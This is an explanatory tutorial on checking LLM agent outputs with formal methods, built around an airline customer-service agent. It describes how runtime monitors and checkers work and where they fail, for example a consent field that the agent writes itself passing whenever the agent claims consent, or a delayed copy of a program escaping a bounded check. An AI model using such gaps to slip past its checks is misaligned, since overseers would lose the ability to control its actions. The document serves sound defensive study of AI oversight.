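# Checking the outputs of LLM agents with formal methods and logic programming

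## What a formal check is and what it proves

Formal methods are techniques for stating in mathematical logic what a system must do and establishing by calculation or proof whether it does. Engineers first used them on programs and circuits. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language model agents, which are language models that pursue a task by choosing and making *tool calls*. A tool call is a request to run an outside function, such as paying a refund, with stated arguments. A language model produces its output by statistical prediction, so a fluent plan can still skip a required step or contain a wrong amount. A formal check compares one piece of that output with a condition written in a machine-readable language, and always returns the same verdict for the same output and condition.

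### The airline agent

The running example is an airline customer-service agent from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent books, modifies and cancels flights and provides refunds for simulated customers under a written policy. The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes the full text of an airline policy. Under that policy, if the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must not cancel it and must transfer the customer to a human. Otherwise, the agent may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The booking system does not enforce these rules, so it carries out any cancellation the agent sends, even one that breaks them.

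Such an agent produces four kinds of output that a program might check. The first is a number, such as the value of a compensation certificate. If the airline cancels a flight for three people and a silver member complains, the agent may offer $100 per passenger, so the correct value is $300. The second is a claim about policy, such as "insured customers can cancel for any reason." The third is code, such as a script that totals baggage fees at $50 per extra bag. The fourth is a tool call, such as one that cancels a reservation.

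### The vocabulary of a check

A *specification* is the exact, machine-readable statement of what must hold. For cancellations, with $h$ for the hours since booking, it could be

$$\text{may\_cancel} \leftrightarrow \neg\text{flown} \wedge \big(h \le 24 \vee \text{airline\_cancelled} \vee \text{business} \vee (\text{insured} \wedge \text{covered\_reason})\big)$$

A *checker* is the program that decides whether an output meets the specification. For an uninsured economy booking made 29 hours ago on a flight that is running normally, all four grounds are false, so the right-hand side is false and the checker rejects the cancellation.

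Some rules concern the order of events. For these the checker needs the *trace*, the ordered record of the tool calls made so far, with their arguments and results. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, a system that verifies agents' plans and monitors their tool calls, formalize the rule about flown segments roughly like this:

$$\forall c{:}\,\text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c'{:}\,\text{NoFlown}.\;\; c' \prec c \,\wedge\, c'.\text{rid} = c.\text{rid} \,\wedge\, c'.r = \text{true}$$

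For every call $c$ that cancels a reservation, there must be an earlier call $c'$ that looked for flown segments on the same reservation (rid) and returned "true", meaning that there were none. A trace fails if the agent checked one reservation and cancelled another, or if it cancelled the reservation before checking it. A second formula in *Soteria* requires the amount of a refund to depend on data from an earlier reservation lookup. An amount that the model made up fails this rule even if it is correct, but one miscalculated from the lookup data passes.

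Checking a claim about policy means checking *entailment*: whether the conclusion is true in every case where the premises are true. For example, the cancellation rule and the fact that the customer has flown one leg together entail that the agent may not cancel, whatever the cabin or insurance. A *counterexample* is a concrete assignment of values that makes a claimed property false. An insured economy passenger whose plans have changed 29 hours after booking is a counterexample to the claim that insured customers can cancel for any reason, because the insurance covers only health and weather.

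A checker is *sound* if it approves only outputs that meet the specification, and *complete* if it approves all of them. A program that blocked every airline cancellation would be sound but useless, because it would also block the cancellations that the rules allow. Real checkers tend to be incomplete because an automated prover may run out of time on a true formula, and a cautious system then has to treat "unknown" as a refusal.

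### Checking an output instead of the network

A formal check doesn't require any understanding of the neural network. Proving that an agent will never cancel a flown reservation would mean proving something about billions of numerical weights over every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), there are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of a thousand tokens, and no known method comes near to covering that many for models of this size. Checking one cancellation requires only a reservation number, the trace and a few database fields. However, approving one call proves nothing about the next, so the checker has to run again each time. The checker also doesn't make the agent any better at its job.

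An alternative to a formal check is a second language model that acts as judge. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a verifier model reads the whole conversation, compares each state-changing call with the policy, and either passes the call or blocks it with advice on what is missing. In one variant, the verifier also uses a checklist that a model generated from the policy. Such a judge is easy to deploy and can assess matters that nobody has formalized. But its verdict is itself a prediction, and the customer's own words can influence it because they are part of the input. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, classifies model judges as heuristic methods, which carry no guarantee of soundness.

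A deterministic check also takes less computation than a model-based one. In *NOMOS*, Yu (2026) rebuilt the *PolicyGuard* approach and found that it added 347 model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations and increased running time by 74% on average. A deterministic gate took microseconds and made no model calls. Yu is comparing a reimplementation with his own rival design, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but one would expect such a gap when a few comparisons replace a reading of the full dialogue.

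Language-model judges are still useful for rules that require judgement. *PROBE* (2026) checks 16 of the 20 policies in its flight-booking environment with deterministic tests on tool arguments, tool outputs, the agent's replies and the database. For the other four, which include whether the customer gave explicit confirmation and whether the agent disclosed internal pricing, it uses a hybrid judge with a language model during training.

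### Four families of tools

An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether logical formulas over numbers, Booleans and other data types can all be true together. To test a claim, we give the solver the policy, the known facts and the *negation* of the claim. If no assignment of values makes them all true, the claim follows from the policy and the facts. If the solver finds such an assignment, it is a counterexample to the claim. For the claim about insured customers, the solver would return a case like the passenger with changed plans.

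*Logic programs* consist of facts and if-then rules from which an engine derives answers. Prolog, Datalog and answer set programming all work this way. The airline could write one rule for each ground for cancellation, and the rules that applied would serve as the explanation. Most such engines rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever cannot be derived as false. A customer with no insurance on record therefore counts as uninsured, even if somebody forgot to enter the policy, so the assumption is sensible only when the database is complete.

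Testing code covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a person or a model can write a proof that a refund function never returns more than the customer paid, for every possible fare. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that are invalid, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how they found it.

*Temporal rules*, like the flown-segment formula, constrain traces with notions such as "before", "always" and "eventually". A *runtime monitor* evaluates these rules as the trace grows. It receives each tool call before the call runs and can block it. Dantas and colleagues found that temporal logic was the most common formal basis in their survey, used in 13 of the 38 studies.

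### Safety, liveness and the moment of the check

A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the standard definition. Treat a property $L$ as the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. Then $L$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \notin L\;\; \exists k\;\; \forall \rho:\;\; \sigma[1..k]\cdot\rho \notin L$$

For every violating trace $\sigma$, there is a finite $k$ such that no continuation $\rho$ after the first $k$ events can remove the violation. For example, if the agent cancels a reservation without first making the check, nothing it does later can change the order of those calls.

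A *liveness property* is a requirement that something good eventually happens, so it can still be met however long it has gone unmet. For example, "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually receives it" can still be satisfied after a month without payment. Adding a deadline, such as the seven business days in the airline's policy, turns the requirement into a safety property, because the violation is final once the deadline has passed. The end of a conversation can also serve as a deadline, and He and colleagues check for outstanding obligations when the agent declares a task complete. (Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" more broadly, for any temporal formula about a plan.) The distinction matters in practice because a monitor that can only block calls cannot make a missing call happen.

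The timing of a check determines what it can prevent. Before execution, a checker can examine the agent's whole plan and reject it before anything irreversible happens. He et al. give the example of a plan that looks up a reservation and cancels it if it was booked no more than 24 hours ago. Their verifier rejects the plan before any tool runs because it doesn't check whether any flight segments have already been flown. Checking in advance requires a complete plan, but many agents decide each step only after seeing the result of the last.

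A check at each action handles that. It can stop the one bad cancellation, but it can't account for calls the agent hasn't proposed yet. Suppose a customer wants to swap one flight for another. The monitor approves the cancellation of the old booking, which is within the rules, and then has to block the new booking because the customer's card is not in the profile. The customer is left without a ticket even though both verdicts were correct.

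A check run after the conversation uses the full trace, so it can settle questions that were open during the conversation. The airline can use the results to identify which refunds to recover and which rules agents keep breaking, but the check is too late to prevent errors in that conversation. In the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 15 studies check before execution, 8 at run time and 6 afterwards, while the remaining 9 have no defined time for the check.

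### Origins

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation $P\,\{Q\}\,R$ for attaching a provable condition to a program. It means that if assertion $P$ is true before program $Q$ starts, $R$ will be true when $Q$ finishes. Hoare's example program divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction, and he proves that at the end $x = r + y \times q$, with the remainder $r$ smaller than $y$. The guarantee applies only if the program finishes, so the theorem holds even though the program runs forever when $y = 0$. Hoare stated that his rules gave no basis for proving termination, which is a liveness property.

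Logic programming came out of an attempt to converse with a computer in French. In *The birth of Prolog* (1992), Colmerauer and Roussel recount how their group in Marseille combined language processing with automated theorem proving. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), Colmerauer and the logician Robert Kowalski found in 1972 that a proof procedure could execute suitably written logical clauses as a program. The first large Prolog program, from the same year, took in the sentences "Every psychiatrist is a person", "Every person he analyzes is sick" and "Jacques is a psychiatrist in Marseille". When asked whether Jacques was sick, it printed "I don't know", whereas under the closed-world assumption the answer would have been no.

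Proof-carrying code, introduced in 1996, is the closest precursor to checking an agent's output. It lets an operating system check a program from an untrusted source before running it. The supplier attaches a proof that the code follows the system's safety policy, and the system checks the proof before loading the code. In the first experiments, on small network packet filters, loading and checking took one to three milliseconds. Finding a proof can be hard, but the supplier does that work, and the receiver has to trust only the policy and a simple checker. With an agent, the language model takes the place of the untrusted supplier.

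### What a verdict depends on

The conditions Hoare placed on his method apply equally to agents. A proof helps only if somebody can state the user's intentions rigorously and the compiler and hardware behave as the axioms assume. Likewise, every approval for the airline shows that the output complies, provided that the specification captures the policy, the facts are right and the tools work as described.

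Each condition can fail even when the checker works perfectly. He and colleagues illustrate their plans with a rule that lets the agent cancel only within 24 hours of booking, but the policy in *τ²-Bench* allows cancellation on three further grounds. A checker with only the 24-hour rule would always refuse a business-class passenger who is entitled to cancel after that time. Language models that translate policies into logic also make this kind of mistake. The facts can be wrong too, because the customer supplies the reason for cancelling. If she claims to be ill, the checker receives "covered reason: true" and approves the cancellation, but it cannot verify that she is ill.

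The tools are the least visible of the three. Verifying a plan relies on *contracts*, which state what each tool requires of its inputs and guarantees about its results. He and colleagues assume that these contracts match the real tools, and abort the run when a result contradicts one. But if the cancellation tool reports success while leaving one segment active, and no contract mentions segments, the trace will contain a cancellation that was only partly carried out.

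The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a verdict to be reliable: the specification, the data, the contracts, the checker itself and the code that connects them. A perfect score also depends on it. He et al. report zero violations for four language models on three benchmarks, counting as violations only breaches of the formulas and contracts that their monitor enforces. While auditing those results, they found that some formulas were encoded incorrectly and others were missing, and they corrected these errors by hand.

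## Deciding which parts of a task can be checked

Suppose a customer writes to the airline's agent, "Cancel my booking, refund what I am owed and write me a kind apology." A program can establish whether the refund amount is correct, but it can't establish in the same way whether the apology is kind. It is therefore more useful to split the task into separate conditions and ask the same four questions about each than to ask whether the whole task can be checked.

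### Splitting the request

A single rule can combine conditions that a program can check with conditions that require judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a financial firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If the two conditions aren't separated, either a judge has to compare the dates or a program has to decide what is material.

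Smaller pieces of a rule also seem to be checkable more often than whole rules. A human annotator found that a fixed procedure could settle 20 of 53 whole rules (38%) from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms. A language model labeled 153 of 231 single conditions (66%) from FINRA guidance and the EU AI Act as checkable in this way. The comparison is rough because both the annotators and the source texts differ. But a gap in this direction is to be expected, since one vague word is enough to stop a program from checking a whole rule.

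The list must also include conditions that the customer didn't mention. The policy forbids cancelling a trip that she has partly flown, requires one of the permitted grounds for cancelling, and requires the agent to get her confirmation first. She is owed a refund only if the cancellation meets all of these conditions, and we assume here that the airline then returns everything she paid. The translation pipeline in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) begins by rewriting a policy as a numbered set of atomic requirements. The numbering makes it easy to see which requirements still have no rule.

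### The four questions

For each condition on the list, ask:

1. Can somebody state it exactly?
2. Can the checker see every fact that it mentions?
3. Can the checker decide before the harm is done?
4. Can it decide in reasonable time?

A condition is exact if a fixed procedure can decide it without interpretation. Adding up forty payments is exact, though tedious. No fixed procedure defines kindness, even though anyone can see that an insult is not a kind apology. Some conditions look exact until somebody has to write them down. The airline's policy requires confirmation before a change to the database, but it is unclear whether one "yes" covers a single change or a whole batch. The airline has to choose a reading before a checker can apply it. Yu measured how often an agent without a gate broke the policy on *τ²-Bench*, and found that 66.3% of its state-changing calls were violations if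 each change needs its own confirmation, and 36.8% if one confirmation can cover a batch.

The reliability of a check depends partly on who supplies the facts. If the agent reports that the customer has insurance, the report only shows what the agent believes. Yu's gate therefore takes its facts from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the model's claims, so the agent can't approve its own actions.

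Timing matters most when the agent can't undo an action. The airline can correct a clumsy apology with a second message, but may never recover money it sent to the wrong account. If the fact needed to check a refund isn't available yet, the airline can sometimes hold the payment until it is.

How long a check can reasonably take depends on how soon the result is needed. A customer in a chat will wait a few seconds, while a nightly batch of refunds can wait for hours. The time needed depends mainly on how many cases the condition covers. A plan with branches has more cases to check than a single call because it can unfold in many ways. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, far fewer than the hundreds that a long software task may need.

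### Sorting the conditions

Each condition falls into one of four groups, depending on the answers. A condition is exactly checkable if it concerns only the agent's output and the trace, which the checker has in full. It is checkable given trusted data or a model if checking it also requires assuming that a record matches the world or that a tool behaves as described. It is checkable only through a proxy if the checker can measure only something related to it. Otherwise, it is not checkable.

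| Condition | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up the reservation before cancelling it, with the same reservation number | Exactly checkable | The trace contains both calls, their order and their arguments. |
| The refund equals the sum of the payments that the lookup returned | Exactly checkable | All the numbers are in the trace, and the check is an addition. |
| The apology contains the refund amount in a fixed format, such as $412.00 | Exactly checkable | The checker has the whole text and searches it for one string. |
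| The customer booked within the last 24 hours | Given trusted data | The check compares two times, but the booking record and the clock must be right. |
| The customer has not flown any part of the trip | Given trusted data | The checker sees the airline's record, which may lag behind the flight. |
| The call will cancel every segment of the booking | Given a model | Until the call runs, the checker has only a contract that describes what the tool does. |
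| The refund arrives within seven business days | Given trusted data, but only afterwards | A payment record settles it once the money has arrived or the deadline has passed. |
| The customer agrees to this cancellation | Only through a proxy | A program can look for "yes", but "yes, but keep the return flight" also contains it. |
| The customer is too ill to travel | Only through a proxy | The checker sees her statement or a doctor's note, not the illness. |
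| The apology is kind | Only through a proxy | Nobody has an exact definition, and word lists and ratings only correlate with kindness. |
| Cancelling is the best choice for the customer | Not checkable | It depends on preferences she hasn't stated and on how her other options would have turned out. |

Even an exact check can pass a refund that is too small, if the database omits one of her payments.

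The airline can sometimes redesign its system to move a condition into a group that is easier to check. For example, its app could show the customer the exact cancellation and a button to accept it. The checker can then look for a button press tied to that reservation, which the agent cannot produce. The customer may still press the button without reading, so the press doesn't prove that she understood, but it is much better evidence of acceptance than the word "yes" in a chat. Conditions that no redesign can make checkable, such as kindness, go to human reviewers or model judges.

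### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some conditions cannot be checked in general, however much time is available. For example, an airline would like to know in advance that "this agent stays within its refund limit" (*Intent-Driven Computing*, 2026). No general method can establish this if the agent can write and run arbitrary programs.

The reason is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Let $\varphi_p$ be the function that a program $p$ computes, which is undefined wherever $p$ runs forever. A set $C$ of programs is *behavioural* if membership depends only on that function:

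$$\varphi_p = \varphi_q \;\Rightarrow\; (p \in C \leftrightarrow q \in C)$$

A set $C$ of programs is behavioural if membership depends only on what a program computes. Rice's theorem states that if $C$ is behavioural and contains some programs but not all, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it belongs to $C$.

For example, no program can decide, for every script, whether the script stays within the refund limit. Suppose a program $D$ could. For any program $a$ and input $i$, we could write a script that runs $a$ on $i$ and then, if $a$ finishes, refunds one dollar more than the limit. This script stays within the limit exactly when $a$ runs forever on $i$. $D$ could therefore determine whether any given program finishes on a given input, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

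*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the theorem to agents that run programs through tools. No guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while letting all others through. A finite blacklist always misses some, because a program can be rewritten in infinitely many ways without changing what it does. An approved list of tools doesn't help either if it includes a general-purpose interpreter, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data. Adding a Python tool to the airline's agent, which could only look up, cancel and refund, is therefore a much bigger change than adding another database query.

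Real systems have finite memory and time limits. With bounds on the context, the stored values and the running time, and with a list of forbidden requests that is itself decidable, Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable too. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. A verifier that can only query the agent does no better. If the agent remembers $L$ entries, each a number from 0 to $B$, such a verifier may need to examine

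$$(B+1)^L + L - 1$$

contexts. For ten entries of one digit each, that is just over ten billion. These bounds come from agents constructed to be hard to verify, so they say little about how hard a typical customer-service agent would be. They do rule out a method that is fast for every agent.

A program can still check one finite output. For example, a proposed refund of $412 is a short record, and a program can compare the amount with the limit in one step, however the agent arrived at that amount. *VReAct* (2026), an agent design with checks built into its control loop, relies on this. Each check decides whether one artifact of one execution meets certain conditions, without establishing that all executions would meet them.

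The theorem also allows some checks on programs. The airline can run a refund script on one booking with a time limit and inspect the result before paying. It can also require a proof for each script and reject any script without one. Such a checker is sound, but it is incomplete because it rejects some harmless scripts.

### Checking an answer and finding one

An output can be easy to check even when it was hard to produce. For example, a customer might want a round trip through 20 cities for less than $3,000. If direction doesn't matter, there are $19!/2$ possible routes, or about $6 \times 10^{16}$, and no known method finds a good one quickly in every case. Once the agent proposes a route, the checker only has to confirm that it visits each city once and returns to the start, add the 20 fares, and compare the total with $3,000. Computer scientists call the class of problems where every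 "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check quickly NP. An unreliable language model can be used to search for solutions to these problems because a simple program can check whatever it proposes.

*Hallucination Stations* (2025) argues the opposite, that verifying a task is often harder than doing it, and also uses a travelling salesperson as its example. The disagreement comes from the condition being checked, because its wording can make checking much harder. A checker can confirm that a route costs under $3,000 by adding the fares, but to confirm that it is the *cheapest* route, the checker must also show that no cheaper one exists. Nobody knows a short form of evidence that works for all such claims, although a solver can sometimes supply a certificate for a particular case. The paper's argument is also about language models as verifiers, which do a limited amount of computation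 per token, whereas a conventional solver can run for as long as the airline is willing to wait.

### Decidable arithmetic and restricted languages

Arithmetic also has parts that an algorithm can decide and parts that it can't. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers that uses only addition, equality and the usual logical words, including "for all" and "there exists". These statements can also express comparisons such as "less than" and multiplication by a fixed number, since $3x$ is $x + x + x$. They therefore cover linear rules, such as a baggage fee of $50 per extra bag. In the worst case, the time required is at least doubly exponential in the length of the statement, but policy rules are usually short and solvers handle them well.

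Multiplying two unknown whole numbers changes the situation. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A solver that receives non-linear integer formulas may therefore answer "unknown" or never finish. (Over the real numbers the corresponding problem is decidable, though often slow.)

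For the airline, this matters only when a question covers many cases at once. If a refund is the fare times the number of passengers and both numbers are known, the checker multiplies them. If the airline asks whether *any* fare and group size could lead to a refund above a certain limit, the checker has to multiply two unknowns. When a booking can hold at most nine passengers, the airline can ask the question nine times, with the group size fixed at 1, then 2, and so on, which makes each version linear.

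The same idea applies to whole languages, where it makes sense to choose the weakest one that can still state the condition. Basic Datalog rules can combine existing values but can't create new ones, so every program finishes on a finite database. Datalog can express that a reservation is cancellable if it is in business class and unflown, but it needs an extension to add up the customer's payments. A general-purpose programming language can express both rules, but the airline loses the guarantee that every rule finishes.

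### Checking the wrong condition

Under pressure to make everything checkable, people often make the mistake of replacing the condition that matters with a similar one that a program can decide. For example, they might replace "the apology is kind" with "the apology contains the word 'sorry'". That check would accept "We are sorry that you failed to read the fare rules" and reject "That must have been an awful week, and we have refunded every cent".

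In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) compares a list of forbidden words with the policy "prevent hateful speech". A program can enforce the list without error, but text can be hateful without containing any of the listed words. Baracaldo considers the list a reasonable measure and suggests that in some cases it should run alongside a trained classifier. It would be a mistake to report that the system blocks hateful speech because no message contained a listed word.

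Franco and Gershenson give a mathematical version. No algorithm can decide whether a program behaves like a dangerous program $p$, but an algorithm can decide whether the two agree within $s$ steps, by running both for $s$ steps on every input of up to $s$ symbols. If $p$ produces any output in that time, a copy that first wastes $s$ steps and then does exactly what $p$ does will escape the check. They write that the bounded question is decidable "precisely because it is not behavioral".

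Field names can hide the same mistake. Rhodes quotes a rule for a credit agent that forbids setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. Checking this field looks like a database lookup, but the agent writes the field, so the check will pass whenever the agent claims to have consent. That includes the case the rule is meant to catch, where the customer never gave it.

One way to find such errors is to write the original condition next to the check and look for outputs that the check would wrongly accept or wrongly block. If harmful outputs that it would wrongly accept are easy to find, the condition belongs in the proxy group, and the airline should name the result after what the program measured.

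Language models did not reliably separate checkable conditions from those that need judgement in a test by Rhodes. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each classified 73 conditions from the rules of a deployed credit agent. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, the models wrongly classified between 29% (Opus) and 71% (GPT-4o) as checkable. These rates are probably inflated, because 20 of the 24 came from rules that the credit agent's own scheme assigns to both code and a judge. No model was consistently cautious. GPT-4o classified only 1% of the judgement conditions in regulatory text as checkable, despite its 71% on the credit agent's rules. Newer models may do better, although a small model trained to reason before answering did worse than all four on the credit agent's rules, at 92%.

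Rhodes then tried a stricter test, in which a model writes the check first. The test accepts a condition only if its check reads fields that the agent can't write, changes its verdict when those fields change, and keeps its verdict when the record is reworded. It accepted 20 conditions, 3 of them wrongly. Accepting every condition that all four models agreed on gave 41, with 7 errors. The error rates are similar, at 15% and 17%, so someone who knows the policy still has to compare each check with the condition it is supposed to enforce.

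## Writing the rule in logic and testing the translation

Writing a check for a policy forces decisions that the policy's author may never have noticed. One example is the airline's cancellation rule, which forbids cancelling partly flown trips and otherwise requires one of four grounds, such as a booking made within the last 24 hours.

### From a sentence to a formula

We start by listing the facts that the rule mentions, with a type and a source for each.

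| Name | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | Whole number of minutes | Time from the booking to the customer's request |
| flown | True or false | Airline's flight record |
| flights | List of flights, each running or cancelled | Booking record |
| cabin | Basic economy, economy or business | Booking record |
| insured | True or false | Booking record |
| reason | Health, weather, change of plans or other | Customer's statement |

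Well-chosen types prevent some mistakes. Because "cabin" holds exactly one of three values, no booking can be in economy and business class at once. If each cabin had its own true-or-false variable, somebody would have to remember to add that as a rule.

The entry for $m$ settles when the clock stops. A customer might write 23 hours and 55 minutes after booking, and the agent might send the cancellation ten minutes later. If the clock stops at her message, she keeps the right to cancel even if the conversation is slow. Counting in minutes also prevents a system from rounding 24 hours and 50 minutes down to 24 hours and accepting a late request.

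With $C$ standing for "the airline cancelled the flight", the formula is

$$\text{may\_cancel} \leftrightarrow \neg\text{flown} \wedge \big(m \le 1440 \vee C \vee \text{cabin} = \text{business} \vee (\text{insured} \wedge \text{reason} \in \{\text{health}, \text{weather}\})\big)$$

But $C$ has two readings, because many bookings contain more than one flight:

$$C_{\text{any}}:\; \exists f \in \text{flights}.\; \text{cancelled}(f) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{all}}:\; \forall f \in \text{flights}.\; \text{cancelled}(f)$$

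An uninsured customer booked an economy return trip three days ago and has flown neither leg. The airline has cancelled her flight home but not her outbound flight. The agent may cancel the trip under $C_{\text{any}}$ but not under $C_{\text{all}}$. An SMT solver can find this booking if we have it search for values on which the two versions of the rule give different results. Every other ground for cancellation must be false, because otherwise both versions would allow it. Testing only one-way tickets would not reveal the difference.

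The airline probably means "any", since the other reading would hold the customer to a trip with no way home. But the policy's owner should make that decision, and a translator who makes it without telling them has changed the policy.

The next step is to look for inputs that the formula handles incorrectly. If we ask the solver for any booking that qualifies on time alone, it may return $m = -300$, a booking made five hours in the future. A wrong clock or time zone can produce this value, so the condition should be $0 \le m \le 1440$. The "all" reading has a similar flaw, since a damaged record with an empty list of flights satisfies $C_{\text{all}}$. A statement about every flight is true when there are no flights.

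### How often language models translate correctly

*Autoformalization* means using a language model to translate ordinary language into a formal language. A parser catches output that breaks the formal language's grammar, and a type checker catches an undeclared variable. Neither can detect a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, and any check that uses that formula will test for the wrong rule.

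The best-known measurement of this gap concerns PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain file defines the available actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Suppose a customer wants a new flight and her old booking cancelled, but the model leaves the cancellation out of the goal. The file parses and the planner finds a valid plan, but the customer ends up with two tickets.

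*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) gave models a domain file and an English description, and asked them to write the problem file. The tasks came from three standard puzzle domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Each file was converted to a graph of objects and facts, with any implicit goal facts added. A file counted as correct if its objects could be matched to those in the reference so that the two graphs were identical, whatever names the model had given them. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote files that parsed in 96.1% of cases and that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model tested, a version of Gemma 2 27B fine-tuned on the task, was correct in 34.2% of cases.

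Dantas and colleagues report these figures as a range for translation into PDDL, but they are the scores of two models under different conditions. The scores also reflect errors that have little to do with understanding English. The models kept adding object types to domains that have none, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored types.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap for a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, which had up to three attempts at each problem. The system accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain file, led to a plan that a validator confirmed, and satisfied a language model acting as critic. On 60 *Planetarium* problems, it accepted 50% of the files, but only 26.7% of all files were equivalent to the reference. With one worked example in the prompt, the figures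 rose to 58.3% and 41.7%. The critic was unreliable. The researchers inspected 24 outputs by hand and found that 3 of the 12 it had accepted were unfaithful to the description and 8 of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern of high acceptance and less reliable agreement with the reference.

The wording of the input makes a large difference. On AutoPlanBench, where templates generate the English text directly from the reference files, GPT-4.1-mini wrote equivalent files for 84% of problems without an example and 71% with one. The size of the task probably matters too. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six models to translate only the goals that video game testers had written informally, and all six exceeded 92%. Autoformalization therefore has no single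 error rate, and an airline would have to measure the rate on its own policy sentences.

Stronger models make fewer errors that software can catch. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 and GPT-4o translated plans into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. With examples in the prompt, 6.87% of GPT-5's cases ended without a verdict, compared with 34.61% of GPT-4o's. But some of GPT-5's translations passed verification even though they didn't fully reflect the intent of the plan.

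### Answering in text and through a solver

Even an imperfect translation might be worthwhile if the solver reasons better than the model. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four sets of reasoning questions. Five models answered each question directly in text, and also wrote it in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, for the solver Z3 to answer. The results differed between two of the datasets, ProofWriter, which states its facts and rules in simple, regular sentences, and FOLIO, which uses more natural English.

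| Model | ProofWriter, text | ProofWriter, solver | FOLIO, text | FOLIO, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6% | 58.0% | 93.3% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2% | 49.4% | 92.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 49.0% | 66.6% | 90.1% | 56.3% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite | 40.6% | 75.4% | 90.2% | 73.2% |

The solver helped most where a model reasoned badly but could still copy clear rules into logic. Flash 2.0 Lite gained 34.8 points on ProofWriter. Every model lost accuracy on FOLIO, and o3-mini lost 44.5 points. Z3 is no less reliable on FOLIO than on ProofWriter, so most of the loss must come from the programs the models wrote. These models are now old, and the exact numbers will have changed, but the experiment shows that adding a solver can make a system less accurate.

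Ganguly and colleagues also looked for warning signs of a bad translation. One of their examples is the sentence "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed", which models formalized in several ways. One can group it as (math or physics) and hard work, or as math, or (physics and hard work). They had models write many translations and measured how much the grammatical structure varied. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones very well, with a score of 0.93 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Flash 2.0 Lite on the same questions it scored 0.54, which is hardly better than chance. And since o3-mini makes few errors on ProofWriter, its high score rests on few cases. Variation between translations is a good reason to ask a person, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because a model can make the same mistake every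 time. (Amazon's policy checker also relies on redundant translation.)

### Bringing a person into the translation

Few policy owners can read a long formula, but they can often judge a small piece of one. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events with operators such as $G$ ("always") and $U$ ("until"). A language model translates a sentence into a full formula and also returns *sub-translations*, each of which pairs a phrase with the matching fragment of logic, such as "do not hold at the same time" with $\neg(g_0 \wedge g_1)$. If a fragment is wrong, the user edits it, and the model translates the sentence again with the correction in its prompt.

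To test the tool, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. Using Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, the tool translated 44.4% of them as the experts had intended, before any human correction. Adding four of the sentences to the prompt as examples raised this to 58.3%, a gain of five sentences. However, the four examples stayed in the test set, and the tool had previously failed on three of them, so the gain on unseen sentences may be as few as two.

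The word "until" shows why such review is useful. Suppose the airline writes, "The agent changes nothing until the customer confirms." The obvious formula is $\neg\text{change}\; U\; \text{confirm}$, but in LTL this also requires the customer to confirm eventually. If she hangs up instead, the trace violates the formula even though the agent changed nothing. The airline wants the weaker formula

$$(\neg\text{change}\; U\; \text{confirm}) \vee G\,\neg\text{change}$$

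Cosler and colleagues use the sentence "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as an example of ambiguity that needs a human decision. But its two readings, $(a\,U\,b) \vee G\,a$ and $a\;U\;(b \vee G\,a)$, are equivalent, because if $a$ holds up to some moment and always from then on, it always holds. A tool should therefore compare candidate formulas first and ask the user to choose only when some trace satisfies one but not the other.

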